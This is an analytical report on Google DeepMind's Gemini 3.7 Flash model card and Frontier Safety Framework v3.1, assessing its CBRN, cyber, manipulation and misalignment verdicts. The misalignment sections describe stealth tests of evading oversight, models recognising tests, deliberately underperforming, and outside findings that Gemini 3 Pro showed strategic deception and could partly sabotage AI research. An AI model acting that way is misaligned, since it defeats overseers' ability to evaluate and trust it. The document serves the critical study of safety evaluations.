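# The Gemini 3.7 Flash Model Card and Its Frontier Safety Framework Report

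## The two documents and the April 2026 framework they apply

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.7 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, on 13 August 2026. Two documents deal with its safety. One is the model card, a short public document in which a developer describes a model, its test results, its limits and its safety checks. The other is a report on how Google assessed the model under its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), its published rules for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable models. The verdicts in both documents are hard to understand without version 3.1 of the framework, dated 17 April 2026, which defines the terms they depend on.

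### The model, the card and the report

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), presents the model as the next step in the Gemini 3 family, with algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning. The model accepts up to a million tokens of text, images, audio and video at a time (a token is a fragment of a word or of other data) and outputs only text, up to 64,000 tokens. It builds on Gemini 3.6 Flash, which according to its own card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

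Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash only three weeks after version 3.6, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini 3.7 Flash Launched; Google Still Silent On Delayed Flagship Model* (2026), but the gains on some tests of independent work were large. The score rose from 48.6% to 65.3% on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of long software-engineering tasks, and from 5.4% to 14.9% on Terminal-bench 3.0, which covers general agent capabilities. In its launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, Google markets the model for this kind of work and promises customers less manual oversight and fewer retries. The same abilities matter for the safety assessment, because Google lists agency and tool use among the capabilities it has to test when it looks for severe risks.

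The card summarizes the model and Google's conclusions about it. It includes benchmark results, intended uses, known limitations, changes in automated content-safety scores since 3.6 Flash, a paragraph on red teaming (testing in which people deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model), and a table with a short verdict on each severe risk. Google refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card for the architecture, training data, hardware, safety policies and acceptable-use rules.

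The evidence behind the card's verdicts belongs in the second document, the Gemini 3.7 Frontier Safety Framework Report, which Google linked from the card only after the launch. Google DeepMind explains on its frontier safety page that it puts full evaluation results and mitigation plans in the safety reports and summaries in the model cards. Details such as how many experts took part in a test, how they scored it and how far a score fell short of a threshold therefore belong in the report. Searches for the report's title found no copy of its text, so what follows about Gemini 3.7 Flash relies on the card. Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers a different model under version 3.0 of the framework, so its figures are not evidence about Gemini 3.7 Flash.

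### What the thresholds mean

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four risk domains. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, help with cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation, in which someone exploits a model's power to change beliefs and behaviour, causing large-scale harm. The fourth combines machine learning research and development (ML R&D) with misalignment, the problem of a model acting on aims its operators did not intend. Google is concerned that such models could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks.

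In each domain Google sets at least one Critical Capability Level (CCL), a capability level at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google's staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define the smallest set of capabilities it would need to do so. Because a CCL describes what a model could do without mitigations, a filter that blocks dangerous requests does not keep a model below it. For the misuse levels, Google looks at uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they could do without generative AI.

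Version 3.1 added the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a lower threshold for risk of significant but not severe harm. Google has defined two so far. One covers CBRN, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out relevant details of its own situation.

For every CCL, Google also recommends a security level for developers to meet in protecting the model's weights (its learned numbers), since anyone who steals them may be able to remove the model's safeguards. The levels come from RAND, an American research institute, except for Security Level 2+, which Google added. It builds on RAND's Level 2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response.

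| Domain | Level | Capability, in short | Recommended weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift TCL | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that creates a material risk of attacks with significant harm | No fixed level |
| CBRN | Uplift level 1 CCL | Gives the same actors uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber | Uplift level 1 CCL | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
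| Harmful manipulation | Level 1 CCL (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
| ML R&D and misalignment | Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Has enough of both that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | No fixed level |
| ML R&D and misalignment | Acceleration level 1 CCL | Has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | Level 3 |
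| ML R&D and misalignment | Automation level 1 CCL | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4 |

The two CBRN levels involve the same actors and reference scenarios and differ only in the size of the harm. Google does not explain in the framework where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. A team member at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, raised this point in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary that gives its author's view and not GovAI's official position. The commentator also called the stealth TCL "notably vague", because Google does not specify which evaluations would settle whether a model has reached it, and thought it arguably the most important TCL to get right. The framework's text supports both complaints. One merit of the stealth wording is that doubt counts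 towards reaching the level, so Google has to be able to rule the danger out.

Google also sets an alert threshold slightly before each CCL. Because models improve between full assessments, the alert should go off early enough that no model reaches the CCL unnoticed before the next assessment. Google may base the threshold on test results, expert judgement or other information, and may adjust it if models improve faster than the safety buffer allows for. A TCL, by contrast, marks a level of risk that already calls for mitigation.

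In the CBRN domain, Google does not fix the order in which a model reaches the alert threshold and the TCL. It concluded that Gemini 3.7 Flash crossed the alert threshold, which indicates that a model is close to enabling severe harm, but did not reach the TCL, although one would expect a model to reach that level, which concerns significant harm, first.

### From risk identification to risk acceptance

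Google's process has five steps. In the first, risk identification, staff look for risks that could be significant or severe and write specific scenarios for each domain.

In the second step, the inherent risk assessment, Google assesses how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, Google carries out a critical capability assessment, the full assessment against the TCLs and CCLs, though it allows an exception for small releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The most direct evidence comes from early warning evaluations, tests of dangerous capabilities that show how near a model is to a TCL or CCL. Google tries to give the model additional software and more computing time in its tests, since other people may do the same. For the ML R&D levels, it also draws on its own experience of using models to speed up research,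 reasoning that no outside group is likely to put much more effort into this than Google does. Google uses a lighter check to decide whether a later version of a model needs the full assessment again.

The third step is risk mitigation. Google protects the model's weights and applies deployment mitigations such as safety training, monitoring, acting against abusive accounts, and patching jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Staff then assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after mitigation, by penetration testing the infrastructure and testing the safeguards. The last step is the risk acceptance determination. What Google needs before it can go ahead depends on which threshold the model has reached.

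If a model has not reached any TCL or CCL, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to the harmful scenarios. The framework then does not require a residual risk assessment or a safety case.

For a model at a misuse CCL, staff must develop safeguards, test them and assess the residual risk. They must also supplement that assessment with a safety case, which Google defines as an assessable argument showing how the severe risks associated with a CCL have come down to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept the residual risk before any external release. The model's weights need Security Level 2+ or other security that Google judges adequate.

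That last alternative gives Google wide discretion. Google may find its security adequate because it matches the security of similarly capable models, or may decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google also considers competitors' products when it assesses residual risk. If similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This makes some sense, since an attacker can use the other model instead, but it also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else.

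At the CBRN TCL, Google follows the same process but omits the safety case and sets less strict requirements because the potential harm is smaller. For the ML R&D levels, Google also reviews high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, because a misaligned model could do damage even if it never leaves the company.

The acceptance rule does not use alert thresholds. When a model crosses one without reaching the CCL, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most plans will centre on mitigations, but if Google judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable in itself, because an alert that harmless models keep triggering is not much use. But when an alert disappears from a later model card, outside readers need to know whether the model was less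 capable or Google moved the threshold.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached no TCL or CCL, so under the framework its risk was acceptable and Google could release it without a safety case. The model did cross the alert thresholds for CBRN and cyber, which call for a response plan. Google released it with updated safeguards against misuse in those two domains. One would expect a response plan to include such safeguards, although the card does not explicitly mention a plan.

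The inherent risk assessment therefore largely determines what the framework requires. Google's staff placed the model just below a misuse CCL, so they did not have to argue in a safety case that release was acceptable, as they would have if they had placed it just above. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The framework's more demanding requirements may apply soon. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google cannot rule out various thresholds in its safety summary for that newer model.

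### What changed from version 3.0, and what GovAI's commentator made of it

Google published the first version of the framework in May 2024, the second in February 2025 and version 3.0 on 22 September 2025. Version 3.0 introduced a CCL for harmful manipulation and extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced ML R&D capabilities (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The framework's separate approach to misalignment was still exploratory.

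Version 3.1 added the TCLs, which Google says will help it spot "potential less extreme risks sooner", and merged misalignment with ML R&D. It raised the recommended security for the three misuse CCLs from Level 2 to Level 2+. Google also described its risk management process in more detail and added a governance section and a glossary. A clean verdict under version 3.0 differs from one under 3.1 because version 3.0 had no TCLs for a model to reach.

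*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the update an improvement overall. It praises the TCLs for bringing mitigation forward, since earlier versions tied it mainly to severe harm. It also values Level 2+ for addressing insiders, an increasingly recognised threat to AI companies, and finds the five-step process easier to follow than what came before. It tentatively welcomes the fact that Google has not published a separate compliance framework for Californian and European law, as Anthropic and OpenAI each have, because it considers the separation unnecessary.

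The commentator's main complaint was about outside review. Google writes that it will involve external experts "as needed", without stating when it would need them, what role they would have or what information they would receive. The commentator pointed out that Anthropic has committed to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google also only "aims" to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) does have sections on independent external testing for all three misuse domains, but the April framework does not require Google to repeat that testing for the next model.

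The commentator also found the new governance section thin, which seems fair, since it is three sentences long. In it, Google says that it has allocated responsibilities across the organisation and has escalation procedures. Google does not say who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Elsewhere, the framework allows "the appropriate governance function" to accept a residual risk, but Google does not name that function.

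## What the documents say about weapons, cyber attack and manipulation

Google assessed how close Gemini 3.7 Flash came in each misuse domain to a level at which stricter rules apply. The model card explains the CBRN verdicts in some detail and the manipulation verdict more briefly, but gives only one sentence of findings for cyber. The November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro shows Google's methods more clearly.

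### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

Expert red teaming is Google's main evidence on whether Gemini 3.7 Flash could give dangerous uplift to actors with low to medium resources. The Gemini 3 Pro report explains the method. Experts design a detailed scenario and divide it into stages, each with a short summary of what someone could find using only the internet. They then try to get information from the model that would take a particular kind of actor further than the internet alone. The comparison matters because a correct answer gives little uplift if the person could easily have looked it up.

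In the two scenarios Google DeepMind reports for Gemini 3.7 Flash, experts found a "modest" uplift over the web, and some of them got accurate, actionable information from the model across the whole path to harm in both scenarios. Google therefore concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold. It still placed the model below the Critical Capability Level (CCL) because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

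These results look worse than those for Gemini 3 Pro nine months earlier, when Google DeepMind found minimal uplift in all four CBRN domains. In three of them, the benefit was largely time saved, since the answers lacked actionable detail or correct sequences of steps. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little new information. The size of the change is hard to judge because Google gives no red-teaming scores for either model and does not say in the card whether it reused the earlier scenarios.

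The need for steering is a fairly good reason to place the model below the CCL. If only a specialist knows which question to ask next, the model offers less to anyone else. Outside testers found something similar with Gemini 3 Pro, which saved time for technically trained users but was of minimal and sometimes negative use to less trained ones. However, the argument is weaker if the successful experts were just better at prompting, since others could learn to copy that, whereas few of the actors Google has in mind could match their scientific knowledge. Google does not say in the card which of these explains their success.

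The modest average is less reassuring, because an average can stay low even when some testers succeed at every stage. Many people can use a public model, and the danger comes from the few who get furthest with it.

It is also unclear how well conversations with a model predict what someone could do in a laboratory. Google DeepMind acknowledged this problem in 2025 and considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and helped to fund it. The trial compared novices who had access to AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Google counted the results among its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro did not provide dangerous uplift, even though the trial had used an older model. Google mentions no laboratory trial in the model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

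Gemini 3.7 Flash did better than Gemini 3.6 Flash on the biology tests among the card's general benchmarks. Its score on LABBench2, a set of biology research tasks, rose from 76.1% to 82.1%, slightly above the two competitors for which Google lists a score. On the harder part of BioMysteryBench, which tests reasoning in bioinformatics, the score rose only from 41.2% to 43.5%. Such scores alone are weak evidence about weapons risk. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google treated knowledge tests as covering information that is necessary but not sufficient for a threat actor to cause harm.

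### The alert for the higher level and the verdict on the lower one

Google DeepMind's reason for ruling out the lower CBRN threshold, the TCL, is harder to understand. It says the model lacks the "nuanced expert knowledge and actionable depth" to complete "priority harm journeys". But according to the next row of the same table, some experts got actionable information across the full harm journey in both scenarios. Google DeepMind also claims "reasonable confidence" in ruling out both levels, although the lower one should be harder to rule out.

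The two rows may be compatible if the experts supplied the knowledge that the model lacked. On this reading, the TCL and CCL verdicts describe what the model can do for the actors Google is concerned about, while the alert reflects what it can do for the most capable testers. This fits the wording best, since Google gives the need for steering as a reason for both verdicts. It would also mean that the alert is not simply an earlier point on the same scale as the CCL, although Google DeepMind presents it that way in the framework.

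Alternatively, Google may have used different scenarios for the two levels. The "priority harm journeys" in the TCL row may include more than the two scenarios in the CCL row. The framework has the same reference scenarios for both levels, which makes two entirely separate sets less likely, but there could be more than two reference scenarios. Google DeepMind's later report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on the CBRN CCL and TCL assessments, so it may have run separate assessments for Gemini 3.7 Flash as well.

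The alert threshold may also be lower than the TCL. This could happen if Google left a wide safety margin before the CCL, or if the TCL and CCL are very close together. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google for not separating significant from severe harm. Without a boundary between the two, outsiders cannot tell how far apart the levels are. If they are close together, the TCL gives Google little of the earlier warning it was supposed to add.

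The rows could just be inconsistent. Google DeepMind used the same wording in an earlier copy of the card, where it promised that the safety report would follow "shortly", and kept that wording when it added the link. A drafting slip is therefore somewhat less likely, but still possible.

The first explanation seems the most plausible, but the card does not give enough information to confirm it. The answer matters because Google would have faced stricter requirements before release if the model had reached the TCL. If a low-resourced group could find or learn the expertise needed to steer the model, the case for ruling out the TCL would be much weaker.

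### What a reader needs to check the CBRN verdict

STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, is a useful checklist. It covers how relevant a test is to a real threat, how developers built and graded it, how they tried to draw out the model's abilities, what results and baseline they reported, and how they reasoned from the results to a conclusion. The table applies this checklist to the red teaming of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

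| What a reader needs | What Google gives in the card |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Two scenarios, without a description |
| Construction and grading | Expert red teaming, without a scoring scale |
| Effort to draw out abilities | Explicit steering by experts; no number of experts, time spent or state of the safeguards |
| Results | "Modest" average scores and success by "a subset of experts" |
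| Baseline | What the web offers, without scores |
| Reasoning to the verdict | Two reasons for placing the model below the CCL, without a cut-off score |

Google has a good reason to keep the scenarios vague, since a full description could help people who want to cause harm. That reason doesn't apply to the number of experts, the share who succeeded or the average score. The most useful figure would be the gap between that average and the score at which Google would no longer rule out the CCL, because it would show whether a model slightly better than Gemini 3.7 Flash would fail.

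The Gemini 3 Pro report would not fully meet the standard either. Google DeepMind explained its methods and plotted scores from multiple-choice tests, but gave only written conclusions for the red teaming. It described the CBRN decision as "holistic" and "expert-led". A reader of such a report could understand how Google reached its verdict but could not reproduce it from the evidence.

### Cyber attack

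In the model card, Google DeepMind says only that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the CCL, and that the company continues to deploy mitigations. It doesn't name a test or give a score, so readers can't tell from the card alone how far below the CCL the model is.

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyber attacks of the previous 15 years. Specialists estimated what each phase of an attack had cost and how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate. Google then estimated how much a model would lower such costs, using a "key skills" benchmark that covers reconnaissance, making tools, using tools and staying hidden.

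Google developed the benchmark's two sets of challenges with an outside partner. The older set contains 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and each tests a single task that an attacker might get stuck on. The newer set has 13 challenges that are more realistic, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. The model worked as an agent that could run commands and search the web. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

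Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 older hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two of the 11 it found an unintended shortcut, but Google's specialists examined the records and thought it could probably have solved those challenges without it. This result put the model above the alert threshold. The model solved none of the 13 newer challenges end to end, which Google took as confirmation that it was below the CCL.

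The rise from 6 to 11 probably overstates the improvement. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro more tools than earlier models had, and it warned against a strict comparison. Adding tools was sensible because finding out what the new model can do matters more in a safety test than comparing it fairly with older ones.

The score of zero is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out a complete attack alone under these conditions. It is weaker evidence about uplift because, as Google itself reasons, partial automation can also make attacks cheaper, and a model that fails to finish an attack may still save a skilled person a lot of work on some stages. Google called the results preliminary and did not report how far the model got in each challenge.

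Gemini 3.7 Flash would not necessarily score zero too. It is much better than its predecessor at long tasks on a computer. Its score rose from 33.8% to 47.9% on OSWorld-2.0, which tests computer use, and from 17.0% to 30.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of business workflows. Neither benchmark tests hacking, but a multi-stage attack also requires a model to keep working towards a goal through many steps. The older hard challenges could hardly measure a newer model's further progress, because only one was still unsolved in 2025. Google may have strong evidence that Gemini 3.7 Flash is below the CCL, but readers can't check that from the card.

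### Harmful manipulation

Manipulation is the only misuse domain in which Google reports no alert. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash had some ability to influence people in one-on-one conversations, but its overall efficacy was below the alert threshold. The evidence comes from human behavioural studies, but the card doesn't give the number of participants or the effect size.

Google DeepMind described such a study in the Gemini 3 Pro report. It recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. One group discussed a topic with a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a particular position and could use manipulative techniques. The other group read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google DeepMind measured belief by asking people to rate their opinion before and after, and behaviour by their willingness to sign a petition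 or donate to a cause.

The chatbots did better than the flashcards on most measures. Google found no statistically significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither came near the alert threshold. A study of this size could miss a modest difference, so the result does not show that the two models were equally persuasive.

In a separate automated test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even without instructions to persuade. Google saw no sign that this made the model more effective. Google relied mainly on the human study because the critical level is about effects on people.

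The human study measures only a small part of what the critical level describes. It compares the chatbot with flashcards, which shows whether the chatbot persuades better than static text but not whether it persuades better than a skilled person. Signing a petition also involves much lower stakes than the decisions that concern Google, and a rating taken straight after a conversation does not show whether any change lasts.

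Google admits some of this in the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, warning that test environments may "under-elicit" capabilities (fail to bring out everything the model can do) and that threat actors could scale up misuse if there were no mitigations. A small effect per conversation could matter across a very large number of them. The verdict therefore gives some reassurance about a single conversation, but much less about a long campaign.

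### The alerts since Gemini 2.5

Several Gemini models reached the cyber alert threshold before Gemini 3.7 Flash. According to Google DeepMind, these include Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (a version built for longer reasoning) and Gemini 3 Pro. *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' published terms, records the same alert for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because so many models of different strength have reached the alert, it is no longer very informative without a score.

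Results for the CBRN alert have been less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to reach it. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the CCL, but further analysis convinced Google that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro then did not reach the alert threshold. Google said it had assessed that model under an updated framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

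The change in framework probably explains much of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a test of laboratory cloning, and its score on a virology troubleshooting test was not significantly different. Those results give no sign that the model knew less biology. The missing alert was not evidence of a safer model, though Google may well have been right to focus more on actual harm.

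The alert for Gemini 3.7 Flash more likely reflects a change in the model. The definition of the CBRN CCL barely changed between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the framework, while the experts' findings went from minimal uplift to modest uplift with some complete successes. Some doubt remains because Google can move an alert threshold without rewriting the CCL, and it has published no score for this one.

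In October 2026, thezvi quoted Google's summary of its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, the next major model. Google could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching the critical levels for cyber and for biological information. Gemini 4 Argon is much stronger than Gemini 3.7 Flash, so this does not show that Google misjudged the earlier model. It does show why the alerts deserved attention, since a model for which Google can no longer give such a confident answer may follow soon after an alert.

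### Safeguards and outside testers

Google DeepMind does not describe the model's updated CBRN and cyber safeguards in the card or say how often they stop an attack. Under known limitations, it says it has recently strengthened its mitigations and is still working on resistance to jailbreaks, which suggests that it does not consider the problem solved.

The safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro give an idea of the approach. Google DeepMind filtered users' requests and trained the model further to refuse harmful ones. It wanted the model to refuse help that would concretely advance an attack, but still answer general questions and assist with educational or defensive work. Internal and external red teams tried to break these protections. Google DeepMind published no success rates for those attempts, so even the older report does not show how much risk the safeguards removed.

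Outside testers helped assess Gemini 3 Pro in all three misuse domains, using their own methods, and Google found their results consistent with its own. The cyber testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but had more trouble with hard ones. The manipulation testers sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. This is useful evidence, although Google chose the groups, did not name them and summarised their findings itself. The groups also tested a similar earlier version, not the final model.

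Google mentions no outside testers in the Gemini 3.7 Flash model card, so on the card's evidence the three misuse verdicts are Google's own, without independent confirmation. The experts in the CBRN red teaming may have come from outside the company, but Google does not say who employed them. The specialist teams that tested the model's general content safety worked outside the model development team, but not necessarily outside Google. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute that began with testing and now includes wider research, but this does not show that the institute tested this model.

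## What they say about AI research and misalignment

In the remaining domain, a model could cause harm even without a malicious user, by speeding up AI development beyond what people can manage or by acting against its operators' wishes while doing ordinary work. Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached none of the domain's three thresholds. The evidence that it fell short is fairly good for automating AI research but weak for accelerating it. The misalignment finding depends mostly on the model's limited ability to evade oversight.

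### Why the two risks share a domain

Google gives no explicit reason in version 3.1 for merging misalignment with AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI commentary, presumes that the two risks have similar threat models and need similar mitigations.

Google DeepMind's earlier Gemini 3 Pro report supports that guess. It warns that developers who rely on AI for research could give a capable but untrustworthy assistant the chance to subtly subvert their work. A model's research skill makes any misalignment more dangerous. It could also help malicious actors build dangerous systems, concentrate economic power, or push progress ahead of the institutions meant to oversee it.

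Google DeepMind sets the stealth and situational awareness TCL at the point where misalignment risks may begin. A model reaches the TCL when it is capable enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

The wording of the two higher levels matters for the verdicts below. For acceleration level 1, people must already have used the model to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". For automation level 1, the model must be able to "fully automate the work of any team" of Google's AI capabilities researchers at a similar cost.

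The stealth TCL in version 3.1 has almost the same wording as Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, which was a critical level in version 3.0. At the time, Google had no explicit rules for accepting the risk of a model that reached that level. Version 3.1 requires periodic assessments of such a model's residual risk.

In the merger, Google also dropped Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which covered models that might undermine human control even while Google monitored their outputs. The stealth level no longer has an alert threshold, because Google sets those only for CCLs. In February 2026, Google could report that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the misalignment alert threshold. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it reports only that the model did not reach the TCL, so readers know less about how close it came.

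### Stealth and situational awareness

According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro on stealth and better on situational awareness. It could recognize when it was in a test but could not get past the test's restrictions. Google gives no scores in the card, so the only baseline for the comparison is Gemini 3.1 Pro's earlier results. These come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and apply to that model's Deep Think mode.

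| Model | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Solved 1 of 4 challenges | Solved 3 of 11 challenges |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro | Stronger; almost 100% success on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, but inconsistent on others |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro |

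Stealth seems to have changed little across the three models, while awareness has risen twice. Stealth could still have improved gradually, since results described as "similar" may differ slightly. Google also does not say in the card whether it tested Gemini 3.7 Flash with as much reasoning time as Deep Think mode used.

The challenges come from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025), which introduced five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests. In a stealth test, the model has to achieve a devious objective without arousing suspicion. In an awareness test, it has to work out something about itself or its surroundings and use it to complete a task. The paper's central claim is that a model that fails these tests almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims.

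According to Google DeepMind, a model could cause such harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and stealth that matched the most capable people's. A clear failure on either would therefore rule out the harm. But a model that can recognise a test probably has at least some of that awareness, so most of the reassurance about Gemini 3.7 Flash has to come from its stealth results.

This argument also doesn't match the new threshold, because Phuong and colleagues designed their tests to rule out severe harm, and the TCL concerns lesser harm. A model might be able to get around basic oversight and do some damage with much less stealth than the best humans have. Google may have set a lower pass mark for the TCL, but it gives none in the card.

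The card only partly addresses the GovAI commentator's complaint that this TCL is vague. It shows that Google relied on stealth and situational awareness evaluations, but it doesn't name the tests or state what result would have put the model at the TCL, so an outsider couldn't work out the verdict even with all the scores.

The remark about testing restrictions is also hard to interpret, because it could refer to the stealth tests or to the technical limits of the test environment. Google also does not say whether the model tried to get past the restrictions only when told to. A failed attempt is evidence of limited ability either way, but if the model tried without being told to, that would also be evidence about its inclinations.

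Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google's specialists agreed that this could affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked stealth and situational awareness. A propensity for deception matters more as situational awareness improves. In separate tests, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, although it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps.

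Neither finding applies directly to Gemini 3.7 Flash. Still, if the newer model has a similar tendency to deceive, the part of Google's defence that relied on poor awareness is now weaker. Google reports no test of deception or sabotage in the Gemini 3.7 Flash card.

### What recognising a test does to the other results

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Google DeepMind reports this ability only as a finding about situational awareness and does not explain in the card how it accounted for the effect on other results. It also does not connect test recognition to the warning about under-elicitation in its manipulation verdict.

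Tests of what a model chooses to do are the most likely to be distorted if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose Google wants to know whether a model will sabotage code when it believes nobody is watching. If the model recognises the test, it may behave well for that reason alone, or it could behave worse because it concludes that nothing in the scenario is real. The same doubt applies to the automated content-safety scores, since they also depend on what the model chooses to write.

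Tests of ability are less affected by whether a model knows it is being tested, but a model could deliberately underperform. This would mostly make it look less capable than it is, because hiding a skill is much easier than faking one. The accurate information that experts got from Gemini 3.7 Flash about CBRN threats is accurate whether or not the model knew it was in a test. Its failures are weaker evidence of what it can't do, and every finding that it stayed below a TCL or CCL depends at least partly on them. The card contains no sign that the model held back, and many models may do their best even in a test they recognise.

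A model's recognition that it is being tested need not distort every result. A high score on a coding benchmark still shows that the model produced working code, unless it found a shortcut. In a stealth test, the model already has instructions to evade oversight, so recognising the test may not change its aim. A manipulation study measures how real people react, and the model's awareness of the study could affect how hard it tries but does not change how persuasive a given message is.

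Google does not report how often Gemini 3.7 Flash recognises tests or how often it mistakes ordinary work for a test. The second rate would help in interpreting the first, because a model that assumed every task was a test would be right in every evaluation without being able to tell tests from ordinary work. Its good behaviour might carry over to real use, because it would think it was still being tested. A model that reliably recognises tests and rarely mistakes ordinary work for them is more worrying.

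Evaluators can check for distortion by comparing runs where the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs where it doesn't, or by removing the clues that gave the test away and running it again. The first method works only if the reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing. Google DeepMind rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output. Those figures are encouraging, but a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and Google gives no equivalent figures in the Gemini 3.7 Flash card.

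Two months later, Google DeepMind's much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covered the problem in more detail, with a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its CBRN assessment. thezvi wrote that evaluation awareness was much higher in that model and that its effect on the results was unclear, with evidence in both directions.

### Automation and acceleration of AI research

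Google DeepMind reports on both AI research CCLs together. It found that Gemini 3.7 Flash can complete individual coding tasks but cannot chain them into a whole research workflow without human intervention, and that the model did not reach the alert threshold.

This is good evidence that the model has not reached automation level 1, because a model that needs people to connect the steps cannot fully replace a research team, however much its coding scores have improved. The definition is also strict. On the most natural reading of "any team", a model that could replace most but not all of Google's AI teams would remain below the level, as would one that could do all the work but at a much higher cost.

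Google publishes no score that shows how close Gemini 3.7 Flash is to automating AI research. Human intervention could mean a short instruction between two tasks or constant correction by an expert, and a model that needed only the short instruction would be much closer.

The finding is much weaker evidence about acceleration. Acceleration level 1 concerns whether AI progress has sped up, and a model can contribute to that without finishing any project alone. If it saved enough researchers enough time on coding, progress could speed up while people still made every important decision.

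Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". This makes the threshold hard to apply to one model at a time, because several models and tools could together speed up research considerably even if none did so by itself. Researchers are also unlikely to have used a new model long enough before its release to change the historical rate of progress. An assessment at launch will therefore probably find that the model has not reached the threshold, whatever its later effect on research.

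In 2025 Google dealt with this gap by inference. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. Google left out two tasks that required internet access and gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the others. It reasoned that these tasks cover only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a low-scoring model would be unlikely to speed up progress much. Since Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold for automation, Google concluded that the model could not substantially accelerate research either.

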